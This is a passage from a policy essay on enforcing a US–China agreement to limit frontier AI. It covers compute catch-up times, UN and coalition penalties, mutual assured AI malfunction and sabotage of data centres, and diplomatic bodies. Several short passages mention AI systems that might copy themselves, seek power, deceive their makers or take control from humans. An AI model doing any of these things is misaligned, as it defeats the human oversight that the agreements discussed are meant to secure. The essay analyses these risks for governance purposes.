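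Slower growth in compute would give governments more time to respond, but the catch-up time would still shrink. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the catch-up time would start at 13.3 months and stay above 6.89 months until about month 42. A 12-month doubling time is close to what Forethought estimates for the later years of Plan A. The plan already includes tradable compute allowances, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a way to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Governments could also consider the response window when setting these allowances.

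Compute growth may slow even without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will become more cautious and large projects will take longer. A determined government could instead speed growth up. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that by the end of 2027 a national project could carry out a training run as large as those expected at the end of the decade if compute grew fourfold each year, the rate in Gan's baseline. If compute doubled every three months, the baseline agreement would last until month 10.9.

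Freezing the number of chips would not stop the window from shrinking if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement roughly equivalent to tripling the chips every year. At that rate, the window would fall below 6.89 months around month 25, even with chips frozen. Preventing this would therefore also require limits on research, which are much harder to verify.

China would have its own objection to a freeze, because a freeze would lock in the American advantage in compute. Letting China catch up in chips first would be fairer but would remove most of the leader's time to respond. A follower whose AI was six months behind but who had as much compute as the leader would need only about five months to catch up, even if neither country added another chip.

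## Who would act against a violator, and how?

A government that discovers a breakout in time still has to respond. In Gan's model, the leader can only restart its own AI development, which brings back the race that both sides wanted to avoid. Governments have at least three other options. They could act together through the United Nations, form a coalition that applies penalties in stages, or threaten to disable the violator's AI projects.

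### The promise to act together

Four articles of the UN Charter set out how collective security should work. Under Article 39, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 40 lets it call for provisional steps, such as a ceasefire, while it considers what to do. Article 41 allows penalties short of force, including cutting trade, communications and diplomatic ties. If the Council thinks these are inadequate, Article 42 lets it act with air, sea or land forces.

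The UN Charter's drafters expected members to make troops available to the Security Council, but no government ever signed the necessary agreement. The Council can therefore only authorise willing states to use their own forces. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on enforcement, so it can veto penalties against itself.

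The League of Nations had made a stricter promise. Under its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its obligations counted as having attacked all the others, which had to cut off trade with it at once. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League spent more than a year investigating and then condemned Japan, which left the organisation, but no government imposed sanctions. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about 50 governments imposed sanctions within weeks, but they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Hitler. They also doubted that an oil embargo would work while the United States, which had never joined the League, could keep selling oil to Italy. Italy conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that July.

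Members of the United Nations have seldom done better. The UN Security Council backed the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. In 1990 it imposed an embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and later authorised members to use force. By then the Cold War was ending, and no permanent member was willing to protect Iraq.

If inspectors reported that China was secretly training models far above an agreed ceiling, the United States could ask the UN Security Council to declare a threat to the peace. The law would probably allow this, since the Council has applied the phrase to terrorism and even to an outbreak of Ebola. But China would veto the resolution, as the United States would if it were the violator. The General Assembly could condemn either country but could not order penalties. In 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution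 on its invasion of Ukraine, then kept its troops there after 141 countries voted in the Assembly to demand that it withdraw them.

Negotiators got around the Security Council veto once, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could block continued relief but not the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. The Council could adopt similar suspended penalties when an AI treaty is signed. But Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran, and no permanent member has accepted such a rule for itself.

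### A ladder of penalties

A coalition would not need the Council's permission for most penalties. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out responses that escalate from a request for an explanation to armed force.

| Step | Time limit or condition | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days | Any member |
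| Order a surprise inspection | Inspectors must get access within 24 hours | The United States and China together |
| Find a violation, then demand more monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware or sanctions | No deadline | The United States and China together |
| Restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the Security Council | Normally before any use of force | Any member |
| Take "protective action" to stop the work, by sabotage, seizure of chips or military force | Credible evidence, and a last resort except in emergencies | Any member |

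The draft sets short deadlines so that members will wait for a ruling before they act alone. Its procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation.

A state that takes protective action must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

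The middle of the ladder has the same weakness as the Security Council. Because the Executive Council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft compensates by letting each member decide alone whether the evidence justifies force. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but the state that acted could block that verdict too. In a dispute between the two great powers, the ladder therefore has few usable steps from a question to unilateral action. A government whose most valuable data centres had just been destroyed would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate.

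Protective action also raises a legal problem. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that states may have to act first because of the speed of the danger. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and most governments do not accept that it covers a threat that might appear in months or years. Members of a treaty could agree to tolerate such actions against one another, but they could not waive the rights of countries that had never joined, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

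Against those countries, however, even the milder penalties would be strong, because the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could together cut off almost any other. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on this leverage because they think that if the United States and China paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They would therefore ban chip sales to non-members from the start, without waiting for a violation.

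A cut-off works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. It could stop a programme from growing, but it would have little effect on a state near the end of a breakout. Scher and colleagues considered a harsher treaty that would scrap existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else plenty of time to intervene. They rejected the idea because people would lose the use of today's AI.

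A coalition could deny chips to China far more easily than to the United States, because the main suppliers are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States itself. China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and much electronic equipment, as it did in 2025. The threat of a cut-off will weaken as China builds up its own chip industry.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

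A state that expects neither the United Nations nor a coalition to protect it may rely on its own threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will do this whether or not anyone plans it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The reasoning has four steps:

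1. One state learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger anyway.
2. The first state cannot rely on a promise that the rival will use superintelligence peacefully, so it prepares to disable the project.
3. It can probably do so, because frontier AI depends on large, conspicuous data centres, a fragile chip supply and companies with weak security.
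4. The rival knows this. It expects to lose the project before finishing it, so it has less reason to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. To make the standoff safer, they suggest that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, keep data centres away from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a project is harmless.

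Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM it threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare such a strike with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They consider it self-defence because, in their view, a bid for total dominance is already a coercive act.

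### Would the threat work?

The threat is useful only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. A government may miss a sudden advance inside a rival's laboratory, or mistake ordinary work for a dangerous breakthrough and attack needlessly. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

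Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections are wrong, inspections could help states agree on an earlier line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested the threshold.

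The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. A country knows when its power grid has failed, but AI companies are automating their research little by little, so a rival may not be able to identify the day humans left the process. The reply about timing also depends on how much compute exists. If Forethought is right that a burst of progress could take less than a day by 2040 under Plan A, there would no longer be months of warning.

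Even a threat that rivals can carry out may fail to deter. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state which gives up its project loses the project, and a state whose project is sabotaged loses the same thing. It might as well try. Their objection can be put in numbers. Let V be the value of winning, s the chance that sabotage succeeds, and c any further loss a sabotaged state suffers, beyond the project itself. If giving up is worth nothing, trying is worthwhile on average when:

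(1 − s)V > s·c

If a state loses nothing when its attempt is sabotaged, it should try whenever sabotage has some chance of failing. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the loss (c) must exceed about 11 per cent of the value of the prize (V) to deter the attempt. If sabotage works half the time, the loss must be as large as the prize. The threat therefore needs either very reliable sabotage or additional punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

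Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is worth making even if a rival ignores it. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended. The point about cost is fair, but companies also use guards and secure networks to stop criminals from stealing their models. If rivals treated good security as a sign of aggression, they would discourage measures that keep dangerous AI away from small actors.

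In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the situation would arise at all. The United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither may be able to gain a decisive lead, and leaders may not see the danger early enough to plan for it. They also note that anonymous sabotage is harder to attribute than a nuclear attack and less certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that attribution does not matter when the purpose is to stop a project rather than to punish someone.

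However, a government that cannot tell who damaged its data centre may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller also suggests that China might not want to sabotage American AI. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, then copy the results and put them to use faster, so spying would serve it better than sabotage.

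Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early on the basis of poor intelligence and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that MAIM only makes it more orderly. They have a point, since states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even if nobody had named the strategy. But if states announced a policy of striking first, each side would have to prepare for an attack on its data centres during every crisis, even one unrelated to AI.

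### What happened in Iraq and Iran

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence of how preventive force turns out. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously but imposed no penalty. Iraq lost one route to a bomb and put far more people and money into another, secret uranium enrichment, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 war. Iraq still had no bomb by then, so Israel may have gained time, but historians disagree about how close the reactor would have brought Iraq to one.

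In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed after 12 days. The strikes damaged the sites, and American officials' early estimates of how far they had set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and outsiders lost much of their information about what remained. The agency's inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for weapons.

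Both cases suggest that force delays a determined government's programme without ending its interest. Israel had a better result in Syria, where the government did not rebuild the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. With AI, the delay might be shorter. New data centres take a long time to build, but before an attack a government could copy model weights and research to another site much more easily than Iran could move uranium.

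None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The closest precedents for an attack on a great power are from the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each considered acting against China's nuclear programme. Both were far stronger than China, but neither went ahead. In July 1963, while negotiating the test ban, President Kennedy instructed his envoy to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the following year. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

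James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that a nuclear power can answer coercion over something it considers vital by raising the risk of nuclear war, which limits what even a much stronger opponent can demand. If so, neither Washington nor Beijing could be sure of avoiding terrible consequences if it bombed the other's data centres. Covert sabotage carries less risk, but the damage may also be smaller and easier to repair.

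### Compute that the rival can destroy

Plan A tries to reduce these risks by making the threat part of the agreement. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal began. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of MAIM. Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that chips in one country might need regular codes from the other to keep running. Each country might also build its new data centres abroad, within its rival's reach, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Seizing or disabling a remote site would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at a data centre outside Washington.

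Forethought argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence works against Plan A. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other side would hit back, and the same fear would restrain the country that is supposed to enforce the deal. If the United States broke the rules, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them. The economic loss from attacking would be certain and immediate, while the danger from superintelligence would still be disputed.

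China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each also keeps its older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and the United States has 80 per cent of those while China has 8 per cent. If China enforced the agreement, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one.

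Destroying data centres might not be enough either. By the 2030s in the scenario, robots and chip factories could quickly replace them, so Forethought thinks those would have to be destroyed too, along with most of the physical economy. The American company Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to relax controls on selling its chips, and the pressure not to destroy whole industries would be far greater. Forethought suggests that, as the compute builds up, reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation but let machines make a decision close to starting a war. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Forethought's suggestion is hard to reconcile with that.

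Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and says they should be, because governments would otherwise threaten destruction in disputes over tariffs. He imagines a Chinese company that develops a promising but risky way for AI systems to learn on the job. If Washington were only somewhat worried, it would use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs or export controls. It would destroy the data centres only if it feared something worse than economic ruin. He admits that governments might misjudge the danger and let a fatal project go ahead, and calls this kind of error the plan's greatest risk.

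One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan calls it only half a deal, because it describes in detail how the two countries could see and destroy each other's compute but barely covers how they would make decisions together. This gap matters more than the choice between codes and foreign sites. Unless the two governments agree on what counts as a serious violation, each will have to guess which actions would lead the other to destroy its data centres, and a wrong guess would cause very large losses.

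Forethought would rather stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be much less hardware to destroy if the agreement failed. Governments could still add compute later, but they would find it very hard to give up compute they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful compute would also let companies use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much of it. On enforcement alone, Forethought has the better argument, since a treaty is sturdier if it does not depend on a threat that both sides would dread carrying out.

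### Giving many states an off-switch

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence is meant to address the risk that two great powers might protect each other's violations or fail to act. It would place most frontier compute in a few remote sites under an international organisation, and give several parties separate powers to stop dangerous work. The organisation could withdraw access to its best models and, for grave offences, to compute itself. Harsher steps would need larger majorities. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could jointly switch off chips even if the organisation objected. In extreme cases, a state could use force on its own, which would also be a check on the organisation if someone took control of it.

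This would let a determined minority compel action, unlike the Security Council veto, which lets one great power prevent it. Small states would gain real influence, and no pair of governments could shield a secret project.

The obvious danger is that a state will halt development wrongly. Suppose each of 20 states could halt all development alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake. There would be a wrongful halt in about one year in three. Requiring six of the 20 to agree would make a halt through independent mistakes very unlikely, a protection that is missing when a state can use force alone. But governments share intelligence and belong to blocs, so six allies might all act on the same false report, or threaten a halt together to win a trade dispute.

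The larger problem is getting the great powers to join. The proposal is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, to which six countries gave authority over those industries in the early 1950s. Those countries shared an American security guarantee, and West Germany was eager to regain its standing. The United States and China have no common protector. In 1945 the great powers accepted the Security Council only with a veto, and the proposed organisation would have far more power over them. According to the proposal, other countries could press them to join, partly by announcing in advance what would make them intervene. Such a threat from a middle-sized European country would probably not move Washington or Beijing, and it could frighten them into guarding their projects more closely.

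### Great powers, small states and small actors

Neither the United States nor China can be forced to comply with an agreement, so each would have to enforce it through steps it could take on its own. The most credible penalties are those a government would want to impose anyway. It could stop sharing benefits, suspend the other side's access to chips, expel inspectors or resume its own research in proportion to the breach. None of these requires a vote or an act of war, and the government can reverse them if the violator returns to compliance. Sabotage would remain possible, and the threat of it may discourage a reckless bid for superintelligence, but the treaty would probably not survive if either side had to resort to it.

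Mueller divides the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protecting the target, threatening to respond, and reassuring the attacker. Protection is expensive because an AI industry has so many weak points, and it conflicts with MAIM, which relies on projects being vulnerable. Reassurance, for example by sharing technology or opening a project to inspection, requires a leading state to give up some of its advantage, but it also reduces the motive for an attack, which threats alone do not.

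Coalition penalties suit violations by smaller states much better. If the United States and China agreed, they could deny a country chips, money and trade, and neither would veto a Security Council resolution to make those penalties binding on everyone. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal but did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, partly because China never wanted its neighbour to collapse. The two powers would therefore have to agree on the details of enforcement as well as the goal.

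Small states that keep the rules have reasons to worry about this arrangement. Under the draft treaty, a member could use force against a country that had never joined, and only the two great powers would review the action. Some small states have leverage. The Dutch government can hold up exports of the machines needed to make advanced chips, and a country that hosted foreign data centres under Plan A could shut them down. Kokotajlo thinks this power might persuade a country such as Mongolia to host them. But two great powers would also have arranged to fight there if their agreement failed, so a host might reasonably ask for protection as well as money.

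Threats of sabotage do little to deter small actors. A terrorist group has no large data centre to lose and may welcome a crisis between states. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose non-proliferation, with governments tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring companies to block dangerous uses. Police and courts in the country where the group operates would do most of the enforcement. The Security Council could help when a government was unable or unwilling to act. It has already ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups, and a resolution extending that duty to stolen frontier models would not threaten any of the five members with a veto.

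## What can diplomats and international organisations do?

Incident alerts, inspections and penalties depend on two governments understanding terms such as "incident" and "violation" in the same way. Diplomats can commit a country to a shared definition, which AI companies cannot do by building monitoring equipment, nor armies by threatening data centres. Diplomats do some of this work in international organisations that include both rivals.

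### Words, trades and messages

How an agreement defines its terms can determine how much a state gives up by signing it. In 2018 China told negotiators in Geneva that it favoured a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that might learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would have given up very little under the ban.

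Diplomats can also draft agreements that leave a dispute unsettled. When twelve countries negotiated the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven of them claimed parts of the continent, while the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims. Under the treaty, no activity in Antarctica strengthens or weakens any claim. This allowed the twelve to ban military bases and let one another inspect any station, and the treaty is still in force. The United States and China could similarly agree to limit AI while disagreeing about how close superintelligence is, though they might then disagree about when to lift the limits.

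Negotiators can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states gained economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and naval powers secured passage through important straits. Experts who meet only to discuss AI testing have little to trade, since they do not control chip exports or tariffs.

In a crisis, a third country's diplomats can carry messages between governments that are not speaking to each other. After American forces killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the Swiss embassy in Tehran passed on an American message urging restraint. A neutral country could do the same after an AI accident if Beijing refused an American call.

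A formal treaty is only somewhat more likely than a political promise to survive a change of leader. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, which the Senate had never approved, in 2018. A year later he withdrew from the treaty on medium-range missiles, which the Senate had approved in 1988, after accusing Russia of breaking it. Agreements may last longer if they give officials regular work that both sides value, as the Soviet–American naval reviews did.

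### Talks without governments

Scientists and retired officials can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, participants listed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its makers.

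Six months later, a Chinese standards committee published an official safety framework warning that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The overlap is close, but it does not prove that the scientists' meeting influenced the framework, because some of the Chinese participants also advise their government and could have made the same case at home.

The evidence is somewhat better for the influence of an international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 noted that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But governments commissioned the report, so it was not purely unofficial.

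In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists met at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons. Some of them proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December Khrushchev took up the idea and officially offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory, but the two governments still failed to ban underground tests.

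### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. When the Assembly voted on their appointment in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may find it is too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said in a statement from the UN (2026) that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Tanner and colleagues note that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's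 evidence.

This restraint makes the report easier for rival governments to use, because accepting its findings does not commit them to a policy. The UN's climate panel is a partly encouraging precedent. It issued its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising.

The UN forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. It records calls for more computing power and skills in developing countries, protection of human rights and children, and wider international cooperation.

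Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help acquiring the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI) as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. A UN process that dealt only with catastrophic risk would therefore disappoint many of the governments taking part.

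The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The forum has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. One speaker at the Brookings discussion thought the UN might do best by coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new ones.

### The Security Council, the summits and the testing institutes

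The Security Council can bind every UN member, but its formal debates on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 led to no resolution. In the 2023 debate, Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

A separate series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration based on voluntary measures. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

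The summits have attracted more countries as their subject has widened from catastrophic risk to development and access. Their most useful product for arms control may be the report that Bengio chairs, because it gives governments a regular account of the dangers. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts had full control of the content.

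National institutes that test AI models formed a network in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. They have tested models jointly to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same system. A treaty that limited what AI models can do would need this knowledge. But China was not a founding member, and the network cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release.

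Members' powers at home are also limited. By May 2026 the American institute had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June President Trump created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues report that he put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gave the institute's parent agency only a consultative role, and ruled out mandatory licensing. They found it unclear whether the scheme would connect to the institute's testing.

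### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an organisation of its own in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the signatories, and reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela also signed, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

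Iran, Vietnam, Togo, Tanzania and others signed the agreement on 31 July. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and three days later foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the organisation had 38 founding members (Xinhua). He said China was the first to ratify and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for poorer countries.

Speakers at the Brookings discussion said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and pointed out that it had no Western members. They also thought China had helped other countries more by publishing open-weight models than through diplomacy. The organisation is still setting itself up, so it is too early to judge, but its stated aims do not include inspecting anyone or limiting frontier AI. It does offer poorer governments the kind of help they ranked first at the UN.

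The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month, which suggests that some countries would rather deal with both powers than choose one. Experts at the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups would still divide AI diplomacy further into American and Chinese camps.

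| Institution | What it can decide | Who takes part | What it had produced by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Its own findings | 40 independent experts | A preliminary report |
| Global Dialogue | Nothing binding | All UN members, with companies and civil society | A co-chairs' summary |
| Security Council | Binding orders, subject to five vetoes | 15 members | Debates on AI |
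| AI summits | Voluntary declarations | Governments that the host invites | Four summits and the safety reports |
| Network of testing institutes | Shared test methods | Ten founding members, without China | Joint tests |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Programmes for its members | 38 founding members, none of them Western in July | A founding agreement |

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have negotiated longest over autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

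Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013. Experts met informally for three years, and in 2016 members set up a formal expert group (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2019 the group agreed on 11 principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

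Governments disagreed throughout about whether new law was necessary. The United States and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (ThePrint). Both sides could accept this phrase more easily than a fixed rule, because it leaves room to argue about how much control each situation requires.

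The convention's members met on 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The proposal then shrank, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

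| Time | Task under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker wording in brackets as an alternative | No key term had full agreement |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
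| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The word "protocol" had gone |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, with "prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer settled its legal force |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and Løvold attributes the last cuts to Russian objections. The United States had also opposed an immediate treaty and preferred voluntary norms, so it is uncertain whether more flexibility from Russia would have led to a binding treaty.

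The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. This is a small advance on 2023, because the group must produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law. Governments still have to decide whether the rules will be binding, which weapons they will prohibit, if any, and how much control a human must have. Those choices also require consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text again in 2028.

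The consensus rule prevented the majority from getting a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it kept the countries with the largest arsenals in the talks. Members have also agreed on bans under this rule. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, which few armies thought they needed. But many armies want autonomous weapons, and some already use AI to choose targets.

Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules should now seek them elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one possibility, since it decides by vote. In December 2024 it backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. Supporters could also write a treaty among themselves, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty helped make landmines unacceptable in much of the world, but several of its European members have recently withdrawn because they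 fear Russia, which never joined.

If willing countries agreed to limit frontier AI without the United States and China, their treaty would leave most frontier development untouched. The UN's scientific panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. It would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, test whether the projects met safety standards, and restrict how companies could use the resulting systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was favourable to the idea. But a UN advisory body that considered such an agency in 2024 did not recommend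 setting one up at that time.

Washington and Beijing would have to declare their chips to the agency and admit its inspectors. They would also have to share intelligence about hidden sites, as governments have done with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Voting rules would matter as much as inspection powers. The IAEA's board can decide by majority, and no country has a veto. In September 2005 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 22 votes to one, while Russia and China abstained. An AI agency with the same rule could publish a finding against a great power even if the Security Council then did nothing. A great power might refuse to join for that reason.

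A larger problem with the nuclear comparison is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. An exact copy for AI would exempt the United States and China, the two countries with the most dangerous models. It might help keep advanced AI from spreading, but it could not verify a pause between them.

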